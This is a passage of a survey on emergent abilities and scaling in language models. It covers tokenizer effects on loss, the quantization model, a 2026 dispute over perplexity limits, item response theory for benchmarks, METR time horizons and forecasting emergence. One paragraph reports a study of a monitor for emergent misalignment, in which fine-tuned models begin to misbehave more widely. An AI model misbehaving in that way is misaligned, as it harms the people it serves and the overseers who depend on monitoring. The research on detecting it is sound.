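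Tokenizers cause a similar problem. A model with longer tokens predicts more text at each step, which usually raises its loss per token. A loss of 0.90 with tokens averaging 4.0 bytes is 0.225 per byte. A loss of 0.95 with tokens averaging 4.4 bytes is 0.216 per byte, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts text better. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

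Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 openly available models on three mixtures of text (web text, code and a miscellaneous collection), all written after the models' training data ended. Perplexities on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his main result. The correlation was sometimes weaker for individual datasets, so a broad mixture is safer than a single source.

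### A smooth average made of sharp steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how abilities could appear suddenly even though loss falls smoothly with scale. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which is either learned or not. In their model, networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and frequency of use falls as a power law with a skill's rank.

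Suppose each token of text requires one skill, the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and learning a skill cuts the loss on each token that requires it from 3 to 0. The average loss is then 3 times the share of tokens that require a skill the model hasn't learned yet.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Share of tokens that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
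| 10 | 0.71 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.00004% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the average loss by about three, following a smooth power law with an exponent of 0.5. But on a test of the 1,000th skill alone, the probability of a correct token rises from 5% to 100% in one step. That step lowers the average loss by about 0.00004, which is too small to see on a graph. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly.

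The example also shows a limitation of plotting performance against loss. The first ten skills lower the average loss by more than 2, while the 9,000 skills between the 1,000th and the 10,000th lower it by only 0.05. As the loss approaches its floor, more and more abilities can appear within a range of loss so narrow that a small change in the validation text would obscure it.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on artificial datasets. They also automatically sorted the behaviour of language models into skills using the models' gradients, which show how training on each token would change the parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law that matched the observed scaling of loss, although the researchers call this finding tentative. The finding supports the idea that many small steps can add up to a smooth curve, but doesn't establish that every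 ability in a language model is one indivisible skill.

A later refinement, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), concludes that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In the example, if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent is one-third for training steps and one-half for size. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the time to reach the n-th skill is proportional to n, and the two exponents are equal. When the exponents differ, a curve drawn through checkpoints can have a different slope from one drawn through model sizes, even if the models learn the same skills in the same order. Plotting both against loss would remove this difference.

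Models don't always learn skills in the same order, however. In the repeated Pythia runs described earlier, models of the same size learned to copy a sequence at very different training steps depending on the seed. Two runs that learn skills in different orders can have nearly equal losses but different abilities.

### The 2026 dispute over loss as a yardstick

The choice of axis can also affect safety policy. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that training a language model amounts to training a compressor of data, and that progress in compression is key to understanding advances in AI. He proposed that developers use perplexity to set common limits, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

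The proposal to plot performance against loss relies on particular abilities appearing at particular levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91 on its main evaluation text. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. When loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%.

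These figures resemble Du and colleagues' loss threshold, but they come from a series of models with different training recipes, and they describe the mathematics results in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The statement about the 0.68 to 0.70 range is at least a forecast, but it would be a much better test if it named the abilities and the expected scores.

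The speed of recent progress on this measure is also in dispute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organisation METR, dated the acceleration described earlier to February 2026 by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models against release date. Size, data and training methods can all change between releases, so any of them could have caused the break. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to show whether OpenAI was using more compute or using it more efficiently.

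Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the amount of held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The evaluation text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a shift towards code in the training data could lower the loss without an equal improvement elsewhere. Ivanov got similar results with code and web text, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but his sample included none of OpenAI's closed models.

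Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers or actions. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

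| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 form a vertical line when plotted against loss, because their scores differ by 22 points with almost no change in loss. This would look like an extremely sharp jump, even though the developer had been improving the models in other ways all along. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.90 would also have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show a smaller version of the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

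The other two objections concern incentives. Kaplan argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

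The two objections about incentives don't undermine loss as an axis for research, where nobody gains from distorting it. Du and colleagues' result concerns models straight from pretraining, so the figures for o1 and o3 don't contradict it. Together, the findings suggest that loss is a good axis for base models trained on the same data but a poor one for finished products.

### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

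Ivanov made a rough estimate of how much improvement pretraining loss doesn't capture. He predicted each model's capability score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, using the date to stand in for every improvement outside pretraining loss. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier.

That estimate may be too low for the period when developers first introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. All 19 models in Ivanov's sample were reasoning models, so his trend leaves out the switch to them. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about a year, from GPT-4o to o3, although Anthropic's internal scale may not match the one Ivanov used.

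The performance of reasoning models also depends on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses roughly as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. If the smaller model needs the longer answer to solve a problem, the ability will seem to emerge at 70 billion parameters under a 1,000-token limit and at 7 billion under a 10,000-token limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this difference because chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, a point overfeed.news attributes to OpenAI.

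Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows how hard it is to separate these influences afterwards. Progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but in the same few months developers were also increasing inference compute, using more reinforcement learning and training models to produce reasoning tokens. One index, based on the WeirdML V2 programming tasks, showed no acceleration. These tasks allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

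No single axis can represent a model that developers have improved in all these ways. Adding reinforcement learning to the total training compute wouldn't solve the problem, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may raise a score far more, or far less, than one used for pretraining. A controlled study would vary one stage at a time. Researchers could compare base models by their loss on the same text, then vary the amount of reinforcement learning applied to one base model, and finally vary the number of tokens one finished model may write. The last comparison needs no new training, so even researchers who can't afford to train a model can check whether an ability that seems absent at one token limit appears at a higher one.

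## Can a model's ability be separated from the difficulty of the test?

A score depends on the test as well as the model. If a developer replaces half of a benchmark's questions with harder ones, every model's score falls even though the models haven't changed. Examiners have the same problem when students take different exams, and psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) to deal with it. IRT estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Researchers can use it to check whether a jump in a language model's score reflects a jump in ability or a cluster of equally hard questions.

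### One curve for each question

In the two-parameter version of IRT, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = σ(d(θ − z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's latent ability and z is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination d sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% as θ increases by 4.4/d. The one-parameter version gives every question the same discrimination. For multiple-choice questions, testers add a minimum probability equal to the success rate of random guessing.

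Suppose ability rises by 1 with each step up in size in a family of four models, and every question has d = 3. The table compares a test whose questions all have difficulty 2 with one whose difficulties are spread equally over 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last two columns give the standard error of the estimated ability on a 100-question test, 1/√(Σ d²p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success on each question.

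| Ability | Score, one difficulty | Score, spread difficulties | Error in ability, one difficulty | Error in ability, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 11% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The same steady growth in ability looks emergent on the one-difficulty test and linear on the spread test. A score is roughly the share of questions whose difficulty is below the model's ability, so the scaling curve follows the distribution of difficulties. A gap in that distribution produces a plateau. If half the questions had difficulty 0 and half had difficulty 4, models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 would score 48%, 50% and 52%, and a model with an ability of 4 would score 75%.

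Concentrating the questions around one difficulty makes the test very precise for models whose ability is near that level. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between similar questions, which are sensitive over a narrow range of capability, and varied ones, which cover a wide range with more noise at each level.

The emergence score doesn't reliably detect this effect. For the four models in the table, it is 3.0 on the spread test but 2.1 on the one-difficulty test, because two of the three steps there are large. If the family were one step weaker, with abilities from −1 to 2, the score would be 2.6 on the spread test and 11 on the one-difficulty test.

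Equal difficulty can't explain every jump. If all the questions had the same difficulty and discrimination, and ability grew steadily with the logarithm of model size, log(p/(1 − p)) would rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size. On GPT-3's three-digit addition with fifty examples in the prompt, it rises by about 1.0 per tenfold increase up to 6.7 billion parameters, then by about 4.3 up to 175 billion. The curve still bends, as it did after conversion to loss, and again either some sums were easier than others or ability grew faster at larger sizes.

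### How benchmarks distribute difficulty

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks and placed each benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and up to 32 answers per question. The table shows five of the benchmarks. The last column gives the average distance the difficulties would have to move to be evenly spread.

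| Benchmark | Questions | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

HumanEval has no questions in five stretches of difficulty, which together make up 42% of its range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, no amount of repeated sampling can guarantee that a tester will detect the improvement. PassUntil has the same limitation, since extra attempts at existing questions don't fill the gap. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to add new ones at the missing difficulties. Adding three questions to each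 of eight benchmarks cut the combined size of the benchmark's three largest gaps by between 21% and 39%.

A benchmark's uneven difficulty may not be the cause of a particular jump in scores. A researcher could check by giving more weight to questions from the less common difficulty levels and redrawing the scaling curve. If the jump disappeared, the clustering of questions at certain levels would be the likely cause.

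### What the ability scale means

To fit an IRT model, a researcher collects the answers of many models to many questions and finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination.

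Even the claim that ability grows steadily depends on the scale used to measure ability. A researcher could replace θ with e^θ and rewrite the response curve to match. Every predicted answer would stay the same, but steady growth in ability would become exponential growth. The logistic curve sets a convenient scale, and researchers can test whether a simple trend on that scale predicts how new models will perform.

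In IRT, a smooth curve for ability (θ) doesn't show that every ability improved gradually. If a group of questions flips from wrong to right over a narrow range of model sizes, the fitted θ may still rise smoothly, and the sharp change appears instead as a very high discrimination (d) for those questions.

Testing a family with only four model sizes provides little information about the slope d. Suppose only the largest model answers a question correctly. The fit keeps improving as d increases, so the best estimate is infinite, and researchers can't tell a steep slope from a step using the answers alone. A question that every model gets wrong has no finite difficulty estimate either. Researchers can get finite estimates by adding prior assumptions, but those assumptions largely determine how sharp the transition looks.

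### Item response scaling laws

Truong and colleagues combined IRT with scaling laws by assuming that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = a log C + b

Predicted score = average over questions of σ(d_j(a log C + b − z_j))

This method replaces the two-step forecast, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Each question has its own difficulty z_j and discrimination d_j, so the predicted curve can bend where many questions have similar difficulty.

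Beta-IRT, a version of item response theory (IRT), uses the probability a model assigns to the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong result. In a simulation with 100 questions of equal discrimination, it recovered the questions' difficulties almost perfectly from two models, while ordinary IRT needed at least 64. But the simulated probabilities came from the IRT formula, with noise of about one percentage point. The simulation therefore shows how efficient Beta-IRT is when models follow that formula, and real models may not follow it.

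For a test on real models, Truong and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. Its 6,612 checkpoints were all tested on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the question parameters from the models trained on five datasets. For models trained on the other 20 datasets, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from 50 questions per benchmark, or 500 in total.

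They then extrapolated from smaller models to predict which dataset in each pair would produce the more accurate model at 1 billion parameters. The share of correct predictions varied by benchmark:

| Benchmarks | Beta-IRT compared with conventional scaling laws |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | About as accurate as the best conventional method |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More accurate |
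| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Found no predictive trend |

Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of question difficulty was only 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. Conventional methods didn't find reliable trends on the noisiest benchmarks either.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on emergence, because a method can rank datasets correctly and still misjudge where a score will rise. They split each benchmark into easier and harder questions, estimated ability from the easier ones alone, and predicted the scaling curve for the harder ones. The predictions were generally close to the real curves, including when they used ARC Easy to predict ARC Challenge.

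This result suggests that a jump on hard questions can reflect the same gradual growth in ability that easy questions measure. The difficulties of the hard questions came from calibration models as large as the targets, so the result doesn't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for questions that earlier models have attempted, and that difficulties may change under a different testing procedure.

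### Comparing model families

The same idea can be applied across models from different developers. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the benchmark scores of existing models, so no new ones have to be trained. They describe each model by a few underlying capabilities and fit a separate trend to each model family. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cui and colleagues object that this requires a separate coefficient for each combination of family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions.

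Cai and colleagues instead give every family a starting level but assume that all families respond to scale in the same way:

θ = α + βx

Here x describes the model's size and training data, β is the effect of scale on each skill, and α measures how efficiently the model family turns scale into skill. If a tenfold increase in parameters raises a skill by 1.5 units, a family with a 1-unit advantage reaches the same skill level with about a fifth of the parameters. Such a difference could explain why PaLM scored above chance on some tasks at 62 billion parameters while LaMDA did not at 137 billion.

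To convert skills into a benchmark score, Cai and colleagues add a guessing floor γ, which is 0.25 for four-option questions:

Expected score = γ + (1 − γ)σ(λθ + b)

The weights λ show how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and b reflects how easy the benchmark is. The formula was fitted to the results of hundreds of language models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Separate skills, with differences between model families, described scaling better than a single overall law.

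The method also gives prediction intervals for untested models, unlike the single fitted curves in many scaling studies. Those intervals assume that skills change linearly with the measured features of scale. If a skill suddenly started improving faster beyond the largest model in the data, the intervals for larger models would be too low.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

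Expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's capability (C_m) and each benchmark's difficulty (D_b) and slope (α_b). It reports a 90% interval for each model. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimates use benchmark scores but not compute or release dates, so the index has no built-in trend with either.

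Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much the slope matters:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A rise of 13 points in general capability would look like a sudden breakthrough on ARC-AGI and ordinary progress on WeirdML. A benchmark can be steep because its questions are similar in difficulty or because each question discriminates sharply, and the slope alone doesn't show which. In the invented four-model family, every question had a discrimination of 3, but a single logistic curve fitted to whole-test scores would have a slope of 3 on the one-difficulty test and about 0.9 on the spread test. Telling the two explanations apart requires results for individual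 questions.

The index is also a poor tool for finding weak abilities. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores, after adjustment to a common scale, are between 10% and 90%, and it raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. These rules make the estimates more stable but discard the kind of progress near zero that PassUntil measures.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using this approach to detect rapid accelerations in AI capabilities. An acceleration across many benchmarks would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test, but it would still be an acceleration on a particular scale. Epoch AI notes that other quantities needn't be linear in ECI, and that when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete.

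### Too few models, too many questions

Human exams can have thousands of test takers for a few dozen questions, while AI evaluations usually have few models and thousands of questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well IRT works under these conditions. They simulated answers with known abilities and difficulties, using realistic values from six language-model benchmarks, and checked whether four common estimation methods could recover them: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

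Across 18,000 simulation conditions, classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood, could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle those benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable difficulty estimates and model rankings, particularly when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

Studies of emergence often include few models, and the models' abilities often form clusters. A family may have only four or eight sizes, and a large gap between small and large models splits their abilities into clusters. Repeated training runs can also form clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found. As a result, item response theory (IRT) is least dependable for some of the datasets where researchers especially want to use it.

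*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate question parameters well. This raises doubts about the difficulty estimates that Sun and colleagues made from 12 models. However, Sun and colleagues used up to 32 answers per question, which give more information than one answer would, and their estimates remained stable when they left out one model at a time. All the fits could still share an error, so the size of a particular gap is less certain than the general finding that difficulties are uneven.

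*Model or Scaffold?* follows a check that Jiang and colleagues recommend. It simulates new answers from the fitted statistical model, using the real number of AI models and questions, then refits the statistical model to those answers to see whether it recovers the original parameters. If it doesn't, the real estimates deserve little trust. Recovering the parameters shows that the sample is large enough for the assumed curve, but the curve could still be wrong.

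### When one skill jumps alone

A single ability scale can nearly hide a large jump in one skill. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 answers 300 questions correctly on a 1,000-question test with the same spread of difficulties used earlier. Fifty of the questions test multiplication, each with a difficulty of 2, and the model gets about two of them right. A slightly larger model performs the same on everything else but gets 40 of the 50 multiplication questions right. Its total score rises by less than four percentage points, and its estimated ability rises from 1 to about 1.2.

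At the new ability level, IRT predicts about four correct multiplication answers, with a standard deviation of about two. The model actually got 40 right, roughly 19 standard deviations above the prediction. A curve of overall ability would show modest progress, but the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted results) would show that almost all of it came from multiplication.

To find such a jump, researchers have to group questions by skill and keep the difficulties estimated from earlier models. If they refit the scale once all large models have learned to multiply, the new fit may rate the multiplication questions as easier or more discriminating, which shrinks the residual. The earlier models must also have answered some of the multiplication questions correctly, or the estimated difficulties of those questions will depend mainly on prior assumptions.

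Psychologists also use person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a test taker's answers are for someone of their estimated ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies IRT to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with over 5,000 questions in total, and includes person-fit statistics among its tools for auditing models. It also uses IRT to detect when a model has changed without notice. Similar checks could flag a new model with an unexpected skill, though unusual answers might also come from leaked questions or a change in answer format.

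Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for structure beyond a single ability in the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark to one general factor raised the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.95 on held-out answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers.

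Even so, none of the six structures accounted for all the correlations between questions. IRT assumes that once a model's abilities are known, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. This assumption fails when several questions require a skill that the statistical model leaves out, but also when questions are duplicated or share an answer format. Residual correlations can therefore identify a group of questions to investigate, but they can't establish that a new ability has emerged.

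Hardy and colleagues also found that the effect of model size was much more consistent for the general factor than for raw scores. They measured the reliability of the average slope by comparing its square with the variance in slopes across benchmarks, architectures and other groups:

Reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of slopes)

Reliability was 0.53 for raw scores, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94% of the average slope. Reliability was 0.97 for the general factor, which supports using latent ability to study broad progress. But the general factor is stable partly because it leaves out what is specific to each benchmark, which is where a jump on a single benchmark would appear.

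Epoch AI's single index has the same weakness. Epoch AI says highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own fields, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test taker four abilities instead of one, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI. More axes can separate more skills but require more data, and a new skill may not match any axis researchers chose in advance.

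### Measuring the strongest models

METR, the evaluation organisation, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In IRT terms, difficulty is the logarithm of that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Using human times avoids estimating difficulty and ability from the same answers, but it assumes that tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer.

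Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and its relationship to task length was close to linear elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest gain in ability within the flat region would look like a jump in time horizon, for the same reason that clustered questions can make a test score jump.

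A different problem arises when models can do nearly every task in a test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers about 3.6 doublings, or around two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 rate. Cotra explained that METR's tests were nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks were often guesses.

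IRT doesn't recover information missing from a saturated test's results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on one safety test, models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units of latent ability. Such differences can depend on very few answers. If all 1,000 questions on a test had equal difficulty and a discrimination of 1, a model with one wrong answer would have an estimated ability 1.1 units higher than a model with three.

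By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in METR's latest assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A single time horizon for software tasks would have hidden the difference between coding and judgement.

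Longer tasks extend the range of the test, but people's times on them are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts all horizons by the same proportion leaves their growth rate unchanged, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon. But an error that grows with task length could change the doubling time as well, for example if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

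## Can an ability be detected or forecast before test scores show it?

Item response theory and time horizons both rely on answers that models have already given, but testing whether an ability is unpredictable requires trying to forecast it. Some forecasters use small models to predict the scale at which larger ones will gain an ability. Others use early checkpoints from a single training run to predict the step at which it will appear.

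### What makes a warning a forecast

Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that earlier work offered warning signs of emergence but never scored them as forecasts. For a forecast to be scored, the forecaster must fix a rule before seeing the results and give an interval as well as a best estimate. The score has to include the lead (the time between the alarm and the event) and the false-alarm rate (the share of runs without the ability that set off the alarm). Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Without them, a rule that raised the alarm at the first step of every run would look perfect, since it would never miss an event and would always have the longest possible lead.

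A detection rule can track an event closely without giving advance warning, so its lead time matters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task starts to misbehave more widely. In 24 runs, both the misbehaviour and the monitor's estimate of it crossed a 6% threshold. The estimate crossed first in 4 of these runs, at the same step in 16 and later in 4. The median lead was zero steps, so the monitor detects the change but doesn't forecast it.

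A forecast also needs a deadline, because without one nobody can prove it wrong. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, make this point about tipping points, abrupt changes in systems under gradually changing conditions. They add that how useful a warning is depends on how people respond to it and on the consequences of false alarms and missed events.

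Small samples make these scores uncertain, just as they do test scores. An alarm that never goes off in ten runs without the ability could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. If all 15 events in a sample fall inside their forecast intervals, the true coverage could still be as low as 82%.

### Fine-tuning small models to move the jump

Scores from models below a sharp break give almost no information about where the break lies. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on examples of a task makes the ability emerge in weaker models, and that more examples shift the point of emergence further. A researcher can therefore measure this point for several amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolate to estimate where it lies for models that aren't fine-tuned and see only a few examples in the prompt.

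Snell and colleagues describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a slope:

Accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss and B is the score of a model without the ability. E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning on D examples shifts E according to a second formula, which they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

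They fit all the constants together and set D to the number of examples in the prompt. To get an interval for E, they sample many combinations of constants that are consistent with the data.

Suppose a task emerges at a loss of 2.24 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.12 after 500. Curves with α = 1 and α = 2 both fit these measurements exactly, but the forecast for a five-example prompt is 1.88 with α = 1 and 1.99 with α = 2. The extrapolation is long, since the logarithm of D falls twice as far from 500 to 5 as from 5,000 to 500. The smallest fine-tuning sets are therefore the most informative, and Snell and colleagues gave them the most weight. These sets often had a few hundred examples, because the small models showed no improvement with fewer.

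The test used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true point of emergence. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of that point (nats are the unit of loss with natural logarithms). They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

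These leads are similar to the 2.5-fold lead in the PassUntil forecasts, but they start from models whose ordinary scores are near chance. They are far shorter than the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for programming problems its small models could already sometimes solve.

The margin for success is also generous. In the earlier loss-threshold example, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.3, a difference of 0.1 nats corresponded to a doubling in model size. A forecast could therefore count as successful with an error as large as the whole lead on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the 3.9 figure comes from the earlier success. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of the emergence law on the same four tasks, so the results do not come from a blind test. Larger models were already known to succeed on all four tasks, so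 the false-alarm rate was not measured.

For a harder case, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require a much larger model trained on the same data. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

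Forecasts can be made with much less compute when the question is easier. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), continuous metrics on the DataDecide models made results on several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. The task there was to choose between training datasets, which doesn't require knowing when a score will rise. Berti and colleagues describe another approach, which uses simpler proxy tasks in place of the ability of interest. They also cite a study of BIG-Bench that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

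### Splitting questions by difficulty

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo found that easy and hard questions can follow opposite trends before performance jumps. They scored each question by −(1 − q)², where q is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the options. Higher is better, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56. An invented example shows how the trends cancel.

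| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
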